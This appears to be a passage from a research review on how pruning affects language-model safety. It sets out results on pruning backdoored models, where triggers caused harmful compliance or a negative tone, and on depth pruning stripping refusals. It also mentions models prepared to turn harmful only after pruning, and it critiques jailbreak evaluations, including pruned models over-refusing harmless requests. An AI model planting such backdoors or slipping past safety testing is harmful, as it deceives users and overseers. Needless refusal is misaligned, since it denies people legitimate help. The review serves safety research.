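| Best pruning method for each trigger | 31.7 ± 0.9 | 28.1 ± 1.5 |

Pruning barely improved on a higher learning rate, even though comparing the best of six pruning methods with a single alternative favours pruning. It did keep slightly more clean accuracy on the style trigger (92.8% compared with 91.3%). The remaining error is hard to interpret without results from a model that never had a backdoor, since such a model may also misclassify a review rewritten in biblical style.

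Some attention heads carry part of a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) removed heads whose attention drifted in backdoored models, and removing one group of them raised accuracy on triggered film reviews by 22.3 points. The experiment was meant to study the backdoor, not to propose a defence.

Hughes and colleagues tested pruning on backdoored chat models with 1 to 70 billion weights. In some models, the trigger caused compliance with harmful requests, and in others it made the answers strongly negative in tone. They expected pruning to remove the backdoor before general ability, because they thought the backdoor would occupy a small part of the model while general ability would be spread widely. The table's averages include models in which the backdoor had hardly taken hold. Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU.

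| Pruning | Harmful compliance (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | about 58 |
| 50% of attention heads | 10 | 43–45 |
| 50% of the other main layers | 7 | 43–45 |
| 50% of single weights | 2 | 30 |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that their hypothesis holds for this backdoor, because its success rate falls by half or more while the model keeps about 75% of its MMLU score. But guessing alone would get a quarter of the questions right. After accounting for guessing, the model loses about 40% to 45% of its ability, so pruning is less selective than the raw score suggests. A model that can no longer write useful instructions will also fail to comply, whether or not it has a backdoor.

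Pruning did not selectively weaken the backdoor that produces a negative tone. At 50% sparsity, the backdoor's success rate fell from 46% to 26%, with a similar loss on MMLU. At 90%, it rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU accuracy fell to chance. The backdoor may have survived, or the model that judged the tone may have mistaken broken text for hostility. Measuring success rates for the same pruned models without the trigger would help separate these explanations.

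### When compression weakens refusals

Pruning for size alone can remove much of a model's safety training. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) examines small language models after depth pruning, which deletes whole layers. The unpruned models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts, depending on the model family, and the pruned ones refused only 29% to 51%. Further training can restore the refusals if its data includes safety examples. One pruned Qwen model retrained without such examples still refused only 50% of unsafe prompts.

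These figures come from a classifier that looks for refusal phrases. It agreed with a human reader on 92% of 240 responses, but it also counts a damaged model's nonsense reply to a harmful request as a non-refusal. The fall in refusals therefore shows that safety training was lost, but probably overstates the rise in useful harmful answers.

Safety behaviour may be fragile because it depends on few components. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, cite evidence that removing a small number of neurons can substantially undermine it, though this concerns deliberate removal rather than ordinary compression. They fine-tuned four models to spread the behaviour across more components, which cut the success rates of some attacks by up to 90%. Researchers showed in October 2025 that someone can prepare a model so that harmful behaviour appears only after the user prunes it,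 so testing the full model for safety does not replace testing the pruned one.

### More robust, or only less capable?

A pruned model may refuse more jailbreaks because it detects harmful requests better, because it refuses requests of all kinds more often, or because it can no longer follow complicated prompts.

Testing a pruned model on harmless requests helps to show whether it has become more likely to refuse requests in general. In Si and colleagues' results, the 7B model gave 21.6 points fewer harmful answers but refused 23.3 points more harmless requests, so much of its gain may come from a general shift towards refusal. The 12B model gave 19.9 points fewer harmful answers and refused only 7.6 points more harmless requests, which is better evidence that pruning was selective. The shift can also go the other way. The Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe and 51% of benign prompts before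 pruning, and 50% and 6% after pruning with retraining, so the gap between the two rates hardly changed, from 46 points to 44.

An ordinary test of ability can't replace a check for refusals of harmless requests. Si and colleagues also tested a fine-tuning defence that made the model refuse every harmless request in their set, yet its quality score on ordinary questions was 8.16, slightly above the original model's 8.07. Hasan and colleagues' benchmarks show that LLaMA-2 kept most of its knowledge at 20% sparsity, but they don't measure whether it refused more harmless requests.

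Hasan and colleagues counted a poor or irrelevant answer as a successful jailbreak, so a model could not score as safer merely by answering badly. This scoring does not show whether the pruned model still follows the templates, but they could test that by putting harmless questions into the same ten templates. If the model answers those as well as it did before pruning and refuses only the harmful ones, confusion is unlikely to explain the refusals.

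Another useful test would be to damage the original model in a different way, such as by adding random noise to its weights until it scores the same on MMLU as the pruned model. If refusals rise just as much, the choice of weights to prune doesn't matter. Finally, the attacker should be able to search for new jailbreaks against the pruned model, on hundreds of requests instead of ten. Handwritten templates that worked on the original may fail on the pruned model for the same reason that transferred adversarial images do.
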